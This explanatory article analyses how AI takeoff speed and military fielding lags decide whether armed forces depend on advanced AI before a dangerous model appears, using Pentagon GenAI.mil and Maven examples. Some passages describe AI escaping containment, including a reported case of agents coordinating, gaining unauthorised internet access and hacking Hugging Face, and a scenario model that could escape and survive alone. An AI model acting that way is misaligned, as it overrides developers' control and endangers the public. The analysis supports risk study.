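# How takeoff speed determines whether military integration precedes dangerous AI capability

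## What do takeoff speed, military integration and dangerous capability mean?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run each new model internally before selling it to outside customers, which now include armed forces. Some researchers think that a future model could be capable of escaping its developer's control and doing catastrophic harm. If AI improves very quickly just before that point, the dangerous system could appear inside a company while militaries are still learning to use something much weaker. If AI improves gradually, militaries have time to field each generation before the next one exists. Takeoff speed therefore strongly affects whether armed forces will already depend on advanced AI when the first dangerous system appears, but researchers have used the term in several incompatible ways.

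### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond human ability. Forecasters use "timelines" for the separate question of how soon that climb begins. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, models how fast AI will take over the work of AI research. Kwa treats the resulting date as a forecast about timelines only, and his model does not cover the later climb from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task).

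Someone can expect AI to reach human level soon and still expect it to improve gradually afterwards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, point out that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with early dates, may be consistent with gradual takeoff. An early start is still some evidence of a fast takeoff. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ran thousands of possible futures through an economic model and found that takeoff is usually faster where human-level AI is easier to build. If it is easy to build, companies will still be using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run when takeoff starts, and they can make much of the remaining progress by using more chips.

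Armed forces have years to adopt intermediate systems if takeoff starts early and proceeds gradually. If it starts late and happens suddenly, they have decades to get used to weak AI, but almost no time with the last few generations before the dangerous one.

### Definitions that disagree about the same history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, timed takeoff by the calendar, from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the equation underneath:

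rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is quick if effort grows faster than difficulty, as it might once AI does the research itself. Bostrom reserves "fast" for much shorter takeoffs than most people now do. He would call a six-month takeoff moderate, even though almost no government could respond in that time.

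Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test for takeoff speed in 2018. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the test defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be an upheaval. It would at least be visible, because four years of extraordinary growth would come before the first one-year doubling.

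AI Impacts, a research group, also searched estimates of world output for past failures of this kind of test, meaning any doubling in *n* years that came before output had ever doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. It found two candidates, both before 3000 BC: a doubling in the thousand years after 4000 BC, and a less certain one that coincides with the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break a pattern of economic growth that has held for about five thousand years. Because the ancient figures are rough, this is only a modest reason to expect a slow takeoff.

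Davidson's takeoff starts earlier than Bostrom's. It runs from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. He chose 20% because a one-off success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

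To turn the definition into a number of years, he measures distance in "effective compute":

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much of it as AI able to do a fifth of them. That is four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. Human investment alone would add about half a factor of ten each year, which gives 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. When he let AI speed up the research and sampled across his uncertainties, the median was about three years. A tenth of the simulations took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

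If Davidson's best guesses are right, AI will go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, then reach superintelligence in less than one more. Takeoff would last three years by Davidson's definition and less than a year by Bostrom's, which starts roughly where Davidson's ends. These guesses don't settle Christiano's test, which depends on how quickly firms, regulators and factories turn AI's abilities into output.

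The economic test can also classify steady progress as a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow for years and still be too small to noticeably affect total output, until it is about to outgrow the rest. Suppose it multiplies by 4.1 every year, which is the recent growth rate of leading AI companies' revenue in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. World output then doubles within one year, after rising by only about 64% in the previous four. Christiano's test would class that as a fast takeoff, although the AI part grew at a constant rate.

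Economic growth is a poor measure of takeoff for judging whether military integration comes before dangerous capability, because a system can be dangerous long before it shows up in world output. Newer definitions use milestones inside the developer. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts at the same point but ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It puts that period at 18 months for a company going at full speed, with half of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety.

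The last capability gains before the dangerous threshold matter most for armed forces. These take weeks or months in a fast takeoff and years in a gradual one, where weaker systems are in wide use before stronger ones exist. A takeoff of 18 months falls between the two, and whether military integration came before dangerous capability would then depend on how quickly a particular military adopts what it buys.

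### Capability and diffusion

Diffusion, or how fast people put an existing capability to use, is separate from takeoff, which concerns how fast capability improves. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it enters widely used products and workflows; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security.

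The historical gaps vary widely. In US manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is a bit unfair, since opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, but it shows why a single figure for "adoption" can mislead.

Takeoff and diffusion can proceed at different speeds because different things hold them back. A better model does not by itself shorten a regulator's review, settle who is liable for mistakes or retrain a workforce. A developer may also keep its best model in-house. Sarma and colleagues describe rapid takeoff with slow diffusion, in which capability grows quickly inside laboratories while the economy outside hardly changes. Some researchers find this especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until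 the company decided to deploy. The opposite, in which everyone adopts modest improvements at once, is also possible.

People disagree about whether the two speeds would separate. Those who expect gradual takeoff generally think each improvement will reach the market before the next big advance, which ties the two speeds together. Those who expect rapid takeoff think research could speed itself up inside a company without any need for customers. Some also argue that very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption by fitting itself into an organisation and learning on the job. This argument seems least convincing for armed forces, where the obstacle is often that somebody has to grant permission.

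Military integration is diffusion to one unusual customer, and the useful measure of it is the integration lag, the time from when a capability generation (a model clearly more able than the last) first works inside its developer to when an armed force uses it at a stated depth. Davidson's three years can't be compared directly with this lag. His model leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it, and by using the word "readily" he assumes an organisation can rearrange its work within a year, which many military organisations can't do.

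### Four depths of military integration

"The military uses AI" can describe a clerk using a chatbot or a missile that picks its own target, so any claim about military integration needs to include how deeply AI is integrated.

The shallowest form of military integration is office access. In September 2026, the US defence department was opening ChatGPT and Grok to its workforce through GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing.

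In staff work and analysis, AI output goes into documents that other people act on. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives one example. A mistake in such a report could mislead a legislator, but people still have time to read it and object.

Operational decision support uses AI to help run military operations. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines satellite, drone and other sensor data and marks possible targets for officers to review. People still decide whether to strike, but they decide faster and use information that software has put together.

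The deepest level of integration is control of weapons and networks. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source, with no person choosing the individual target. Harpy is very simple by today's standards, which shows that a system can be deeply integrated without being very capable. Armed forces have trusted narrow machines with lethal control for decades because they could predict what the machines would do. A general-purpose model in the same position would be much harder to predict.

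User counts are weak evidence of how deeply a military has integrated AI. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In the same month, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) put the number of heavy users at about a quarter of that. Even heavy use is weaker than dependence. A decent test of dependence is to ask what would stop if someone switched the system off. An office worker would go back to typing, but a headquarters that had reorganised its targeting around an AI system and moved its analysts elsewhere would struggle to keep targeting.

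### Dangerous capability and loss of control

Dangerous capability here means enough ability that a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) could escape its developer's control and do catastrophic harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. A system can be dangerously capable without a loss of control if its aims are acceptable or its developer contains it well.

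*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which control could fail. A misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors, or it could escape containment and act outside its intended environment. As an example of the second, the paper cites roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test. The agents coordinated with each other, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious containment failure, but a full loss of control would have to be more lasting, such as systems that keep running on outside computers after their operators try to stop them.

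The level of capability that counts as dangerous depends on the defences in place at the time. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new capabilities by whether they meaningfully change existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws faster than any human is a grave threat to unpatched systems, but a much smaller one if defenders have already used an equally good model to find and fix the same flaws.

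Defences improve faster in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues observe that attack and defence in hacking are both largely digital, so both could move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer every dose of vaccine. Takeoff speed therefore affects the threshold for dangerous capability as well as the time AI takes to reach it. After a fast takeoff, the world still has the defences it had a few months earlier, so a weaker system can overwhelm them.

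AI may also cross the threshold in one domain first. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in hacking or mathematics long before it does so generally, and they find this hopeful because society would have more time to respond. It is less reassuring about escape, because getting out of a developer's computers is largely a hacking problem, and a model could be mediocre at biology, strategy and persuasion and still do it. Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity for good, but he says his framework cannot date narrower milestones such as superhuman deception. Because those milestones could come earlier, the end of his takeoff is best read as the latest point by which danger would begin.

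How dangerous a model is depends on its access as well as its ability. A model that already holds valid credentials on a military network does not have to break into it, so it could do serious damage there with less skill than it would need to escape from a sealed test environment. Deeper military integration can therefore lower the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, even if the model itself does not improve.

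## Why would takeoff speed decide which comes first?

A military can field a model only after a company has built it, and testing, approving and learning to use the model all take time. The company keeps building better models in the meantime. Whether military integration or dangerous capability comes first therefore depends on how the military's delay compares with the time between models.

### The argument in steps

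The argument has four premises:

1. Each capability generation first works inside its developer, and one of them will be the first with dangerous capability.
2. An armed force fields a generation only after an integration lag, which starts on the day the generation first works.
3. Takeoff speed sets how much time separates the last few generations before the dangerous one.
4. The lag does not shrink as fast as those gaps do.

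If all four premises are true, then in a fast takeoff the dangerous generation arrives before armed forces have fielded its immediate predecessors, and in a gradual takeoff it arrives afterwards. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because a fast takeoff here means one whose last steps take weeks or months. The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt.

The argument also assumes that armed forces want each new generation of AI. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one reason they would is that a state that achieves a breakthrough can still fall behind if it doesn't build the new capability into its operations.

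The same reasoning fits into an inequality. Let *t* be the date when a generation first works inside its developer, *L* the integration lag, and *T* the date when the dangerous generation first works. An armed force has the earlier generation in the field by the time the dangerous one exists only if

t + L ≤ T

Subtracting *t* from both sides gives L ≤ T − t, so the lag has to fit into the time between the two generations. For the generation just before the dangerous one, that time is a single gap. An armed force therefore fields each generation before the next exists only while its lag is shorter than the gap between generations. If its lag is longer, it is behind by a constant number of generations when the gaps stay the same and by a growing number when they shrink.

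### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are six generations, numbered 0 to 5, and generation 5 is the dangerous one. Generation 0 first works at month 0. In the gradual takeoff a new generation follows every six months, so generation 5 arrives at month 30. In the fast takeoff the first gap is also six months, but each later gap is half as long as the one before:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 11.625 months

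Generation 5 then arrives at about month 11.6. The table shows which generations a military has in the field at that point, for each of three hypothetical lags.

| Integration lag | Gradual takeoff (generation 5 at month 30) | Fast takeoff (generation 5 at month 11.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0 to 3 | 0 only |
| 4 months | 0 to 4 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 month | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |

In the fast takeoff, for example, generation 1 first works at month 6 and reaches a military with a four-month lag at month 10, which is in time. Generation 2 first works at month 9 and would reach that military at month 13, more than a month after generation 5 exists.

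The military with a nine-month lag is two generations behind the dangerous model in the gradual takeoff and five behind in the fast one, although its procedures are the same in both. Cutting the lag to one month would narrow the gap by one generation in the gradual takeoff and three in the fast one, so faster adoption helps more when progress is faster. In the fast takeoff, even a military with a one-month lag would miss generation 4, which first works only 11 days before generation 5.

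The fast takeoff's shorter length explains only part of the difference. If the same five generations arrived at even intervals over 11.6 months, the military with a four-month lag would have fielded generations 0 to 3 by the end, instead of just 0 and 1. The shrinking gaps between generations push most of the progress into the last few weeks, when a military has no time to react.

Every entry in the table includes at least generation 0, so "which comes first" is partly a matter of degree. If a military has only generation 0 when generation 5 appears, the order is close to purely laboratory-first. If it has generations 0 to 4, the order is clearly military-first, and if it has 0 to 3, the order is somewhere in between. An order counts as military-first because armed forces already rely on the models just below the dangerous generation, even though that generation itself still appears inside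 the company first.

### What follows from the inequality

Only progress before the threshold affects the order. Whether a company spends ten years stuck on generation 5 or goes from there to superintelligence in a week, the military would have had the same models in the field when generation 5 appeared. Speed after the threshold does matter a great deal for how long people have to respond.

Which comes first therefore depends heavily on when any acceleration happens, so people who agree about how fast AI will eventually improve can still disagree about the order. In his *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guesses that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research, though he says that bottlenecks such as expensive experiments might prevent this. A tenfold speed-up would cut a six-month gap between generations to about 18 days. He adds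 that the speed-up might come just when extremely dangerous capabilities appear. If the dangerous model arrives slightly before the speed-up, militaries will have had six months between generations up to that point. If it arrives slightly after, even a military with a one-month lag will not have integrated the previous generation when it appears.

The usual measures of takeoff can also make the relevant period look too short. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year. He gives only about a 10% chance that it will go from a fifth of AI research to all of it that quickly. He expects AI to take over AI research sooner than other work, so by the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, the automation of AI research will already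 be well advanced. The AI research measure is the better guide to whether military integration or dangerous capability comes first, because the dangerous generation of AI will first work inside AI companies.

The answer also depends on the depth of integration, so the same military can be early in some uses of AI and late in others. The three rows of the table can be read as a single military that lags by one month in office tools, four months in decision support and nine months in weapons. When generation 5 appears in the fast takeoff, this military's clerks have generation 3, its targeting staff have generation 1 and its weapons run on generation 0.

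Real lags probably differ in the same direction. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as its main case. Software for analysis and decision support avoids some of the worst obstacles because it doesn't have to be mass-produced, it is cheaper to test, and nonlethal tools need less oversight. Small drones also have little room for computers and batteries. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models able to run on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. The lag for a small weapon therefore includes the time engineers need to shrink a model until it fits, and some generations of models may never fit.

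A long wait before a fast takeoff would leave weaker AI widely fielded, but it would not give the military time to field the last generations. Suppose the first gap in the fast takeoff lasts ten years instead of six months, and the later gaps stay the same. The military with a nine-month lag has more than nine years to build generation 0 into its offices, headquarters and weapons, and may come to depend on it completely. But generation 5 still arrives less than six months after generation 1, so the military has fielded nothing newer than generation 0 by then.

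Davidson gives a reason to expect this combination in his longer *Takeoff speeds report*. If the difficulty of building human-level AI is held fixed, a faster takeoff goes with a longer wait for it, because earlier systems have done less to speed up research. His simulations linked fast takeoffs with AI that is easy to build, but they varied the difficulty.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers a similar trade-off for safety research. The case for an early, gradual takeoff depends partly on time during takeoff being more useful than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. Time during takeoff is also more useful to armed forces, since a year near the end of a gradual takeoff lets them practice with generation 3 or 4 instead of the generation 0 systems they have before it.

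### If the lag is not fixed

The table uses the same fielding time for generation 4 as for generation 0. AI could shorten the time for later generations by writing the test plans, adapting the software and training the users. Suppose the military needs four months to field generation 0, and the time halves with each generation. In the fast takeoff, it then fields generation 4 at month 11.5, about four days before generation 5 appears. In this case it fields every generation before the next one appears, so takeoff speed makes no difference to the order.

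Which comes first then depends on whether the lag can shrink as quickly as the gaps. In this example, the military has about a week to field generation 4. If testing and approval always take at least a month, it gets no further than generation 3. Some minimum seems likely as long as people have to sign off on each model, and it would probably be much higher for weapons than for office tools.

Existing systems may already shorten the lag for later models, so the lag for the first model in a new role may be a poor guide to the lag for its successors. Steckler notes that the Maven Smart System, in development since 2017, relied mainly on computer vision before recently adding newer models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to a US intelligence official he cites, computer vision had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised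 it to 5,000. The platform took years to build, but once it existed, developers could add a better model without starting again.

Davidson says delays may shorten as AI advances, in which case AI's effects on the world would grow faster than its capabilities. In his extreme case, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic impact until a misaligned system that no longer needs anyone's permission suddenly disempowers humanity.

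War would also shorten the lag, but wouldn't eliminate it. Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to remove political obstacles first and bureaucratic ones soon after. Military culture would change more slowly, and some technical and industrial problems would remain however much money governments spent. He points out that the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. These delays occurred even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for its survival.

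*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that pressure to deploy AI in smaller wars makes it more likely that someone will use a capable but misaligned agent in a crucial role. The paper leaves open whether leaders at war would choose a powerful system over a predictable one. If they prefer predictability, war may shorten the lag less than its urgency suggests.

Armed forces could also save time by testing less. Steckler thinks this tends to backfire, because troops either refuse to use unready equipment or use it at greater risk to themselves and the mission. If they refuse, the military has delivered the system on schedule but barely integrated it.

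Alarm can also delay military integration. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that worries about military AI sometimes delay its wider use in the Pentagon, and that these delays are misguided because the Pentagon already has rules on human oversight and accountability. A frightening incident could cause a much longer delay. If a government suspended military use after an accident with generation 3 but let companies continue their work, dangerous capability could emerge in a laboratory before military integration, even in a gradual takeoff.

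### Release dates, updates and the threshold

Outsiders usually see only a model's release, which can come well after it first works. The integration lag is therefore the time the developer keeps the model to itself plus the time the military then takes to field it.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, illustrates both. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it to speed up its own research. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after competitors have matched its previous public model. The Pentagon starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. By January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team has found that the next model, Agent-2, might be able to escape and survive on its own. The story shows how a military can be a model generation behind before it starts its own paperwork, though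 it is not evidence that events will happen this way.

A release delay can change the order by itself. Suppose the developer holds back each model for three months, so that the military with a one-month lag now has a total lag of four months. In the gradual takeoff, the military still fields generations 0 to 4. In the fast takeoff, its newest model drops from generation 3 to generation 1. Government access before release would remove some of this delay.

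People may also fail to recognise the dangerous generation when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that tests can measure how well a model performs narrow tasks, but the broad abilities of most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. A military could put generation 5 itself into service before anyone realises it has crossed the threshold.

"Generation" is a simplification as well. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so there is no single date on which the model is finished. The argument still works for continuous improvement. If *C(t)* is the best capability inside the developer at time *t*, a military with lag *L* has *C(T − L)* when the dangerous level arrives, and its shortfall is

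C(T) − C(T − L)

This is the progress the developer made during the last *L* months before the threshold. Frequent updates probably widen the difference between shallow and deep integration. An office chatbot that runs on a company's servers can switch to a new version overnight, but if a weapon needs new tests for every version, testers may approve one that the developer replaced months earlier.

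The number of generations a military is behind may also not show how much less useful its AI is. Sarma and colleagues describe the gradual view as one in which AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. If that is right, a military with generation 4 has AI nearly as useful as generation 5. But a small technical difference can have a large effect when each advance helps produce the next. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.99 more, and grows exponentially if each causes 1.01. If generation 5 is the first that can keep improving itself, a military with generation 4 could have far weaker AI despite being only one generation behind.

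Finally, military access can itself make a model dangerous sooner, but the inequality assumes the date *T* depends only on the developer. Suppose generation 4 is safe inside the company but dangerous once it has access to a weapons network. In the gradual takeoff, a military with a one-month lag gives it that access at month 25, five months before generation 5 exists.

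## How long do militaries take to field new AI models?

The lags of one, four and nine months in the example above were hypothetical. Real lags are hard to measure because developers rarely announce when a model first worked internally, and armed forces rarely announce which version they use. The United States discloses more than most countries. In 2026 its defence department set a deadline for fielding new models, missed it with ChatGPT, and had to replace the main model in its classified systems within months. These events allow rough estimates of the lag for office tools and decision support. Most of the evidence on weapons comes from acquisition records and earlier technologies.

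### The 30-day target

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the defence department, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which supplies AI tools across the department, to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", so vendors that are slow to deliver updates could lose contracts.

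The 30-day target covers only part of the integration lag, because it starts at public release. Hegseth also didn't specify how deeply the military must integrate new models. He wanted rapid updates "across all echelons", but the department could put every new chatbot on its office computers within 30 days, leave its targeting software unchanged and still fairly claim to have met the deadline.

Much of the memorandum concerns the causes of delay. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant an authorisation to operate, and Hegseth wanted offices to accept each other's authorisations quickly instead of repeating the work. He ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. He told programme managers to buy modular systems, so that another company can replace one component without the main contractor's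 help. The CDAO must measure and report each month how fast the strategy's main projects deploy AI.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement among officials rather than the aims of AI systems. Either way, he wanted the department to accept more risk in return for speed. If his orders work, they will weaken the premise that the fielding lag shrinks more slowly than the gaps between model generations, because they target the approvals that would otherwise limit how short the lag can get.

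### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

The department's GenAI.mil platform opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. At about the same time, officials signed an agreement with xAI to add its Grok models, which the department promised "soon" in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Tucker reports that work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June, Mohammed Husain of OpenAI said he expected an announcement in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026).

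ChatGPT and Grok both went live on 31 August. For ChatGPT, that was six to seven months after work on it began and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had forecast. For Grok, it was at least eight months after the agreement to put it on the platform. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) gives the delay as more than a year, measured from the signing of the underlying contract.

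The age of the model is better evidence of the integration lag than the age of the contract. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said staff could use GPT-5.4 at launch and would get GPT-5.6 soon. Amazon had offered GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on its Bedrock cloud service since early June. GPT-5.4 was therefore at least ten weeks old when Pentagon staff got it, more than twice the 30-day target, and two versions behind OpenAI's newest model.

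The full lag was at least ten weeks, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.4 working before Amazon could offer it. If OpenAI used the model internally for at least a month first, the lag was more than three months.

Most of this delay came from making a version for GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive military information, rather than from OpenAI's dealings with government in general. Civilian agencies had used ChatGPT since at least January 2025, and Nextgov reports that federal workers could get GPT-5.4 through Amazon in June. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. Its staff have to find enough computing power, keep track of users with different security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate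 what people will ask it to do.

While they build, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get into the environment or the model could get out. Checking whether the model could get out helps guard against loss of control, but it takes time. A military that tested less could field a model sooner but know less about whether it can escape.

As with Maven, later versions should be quicker to add than the first. The time between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 arriving on GenAI.mil would therefore be a better guide to future lags than the six or seven months it took to add ChatGPT.

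### Fast uptake of a shallow tool

Staff took up GenAI.mil quickly after it opened. Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The platform had already passed a million unique users in February, as the department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By 31 August the department put the figure at 1.7 million, more than half of its roughly 3 million personnel.

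Some of this growth came from orders, so the user count partly measures compliance. Military Times (2026) reports that in January the Navy made GenAI.mil its required platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work and gave its commands until 30 April to switch. Two whole services, the Navy and the Marine Corps, therefore had less than four months to move, which is fast for a military.

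For office tools, approval seems to take longer than adoption. But the tools that people adopted quickly are limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said in September that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox or other software, or use it to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

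That last complaint seems inconsistent with Nextgov's report that users had built more than 100,000 agents by late April. Permissions may differ between offices, or the official may have meant something more capable. One person's estimate of a twelvefold difference is weak evidence of its true size, but it does show how a military can have a fairly recent model and still get much less out of it than a civilian would.

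The platform was also slow to reach classified work. In his memorandum, Hegseth called for GenAI.mil to offer leading models at all classification levels. When ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly eight months later, they had approval for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Cameron Stanley, head of the chief AI office, had said earlier in the year that the department was looking at higher levels, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil* (2026).

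### Replacing Claude in classified systems

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. The military used it through Palantir in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplied targeting information during the US campaign in Iran, according to McNamee's summary of Washington Post reporting.

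These uses are better evidence of how deeply militaries have integrated AI than of how quickly they field new models. Claude is a series of models, so an operation in 2026 could have relied on a version that was already a year old.

In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered the government to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, carried by Prensa Libre, 2026). The replacement took about seven months, roughly one more than Trump had allowed.

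Palantir and the military replaced Claude sooner in Maven. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all of the Maven work had changed over "months ago". If that means at least two months, the replacement took less than five months. Soon after Trump's order, the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone had written that the change would be painful because Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's technology. Engineers tend to tune prompts to how one model responds, so they have to rewrite and retest many of them for another.

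Seven months is only a rough guide to the integration lag, because replacing a model differs from fielding a new generation. It probably overstates the time needed to install the next version from the same supplier, since the Pentagon could keep most of its old prompts. But it understates the lag for something new, because the Pentagon had a presidential order, trained users and a working platform, and other customers had already used the models for some time.

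Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was defending his own department's decision, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality. But it suggests that some targeting and intelligence staff had ChatGPT before the clerks did. If Maven's users switched to ChatGPT when they left Claude, they were using it weeks or months before it became available on GenAI.mil.

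The earlier example assumed the opposite order, with office tools having the shortest lag. Deeper integration usually adds delay, but urgency can outweigh it. GenAI.mil users already had Gemini and could wait for a second chatbot, while Maven had to replace the only model it was using.

The episode is also the best evidence so far that the military can become dependent on a model. Two sources told the Washington Post that the military would keep using Claude in the Iran campaign until a replacement was ready, even though the president had ordered the government to drop it. Michael later called it a mistake to rely on a single model. With several suppliers already approved, the department could replace one much faster next time. If it had no approved alternative, withdrawing a model that turned out to be unsafe could also take months, unless commanders were willing to work without it.

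### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO, the office responsible for the 30-day target, as the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley said at the time that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name is not evidence that the Pentagon had fielded superintelligence.

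In September, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that the new term marks no technical milestone and doesn't change existing AI regulations. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The programmes and contracts of DOD's frontier AI office continued under the new name.

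The reorganisation may still affect how quickly the military adopts AI, and it has made the lag harder to measure. The website used to describe the office's structure but now lists two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme, and an unnamed source told Vincent that its director had left the job and several other senior posts were empty. Vacancies like these could slow approvals, but there is no public evidence yet that they have.

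### Weapons

The longest estimates are for weapons programmes. In its 2025 assessment, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that major weapons programmes would take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, about 24 generations would appear in that time.

The comparison overstates the delay if a weapon's AI can be updated separately from its hardware. Most of those 12 years go into designing, building and testing hardware such as ships, aircraft and missiles. A warship can receive new software long after its launch, and Hegseth's order to buy modular systems is meant to allow such updates. The GAO's figure is right for a weapon whose AI is chosen at the start and is hard to change later. If the model can be replaced, the lag after the first delivery would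 depend mostly on how long each new version takes to test.

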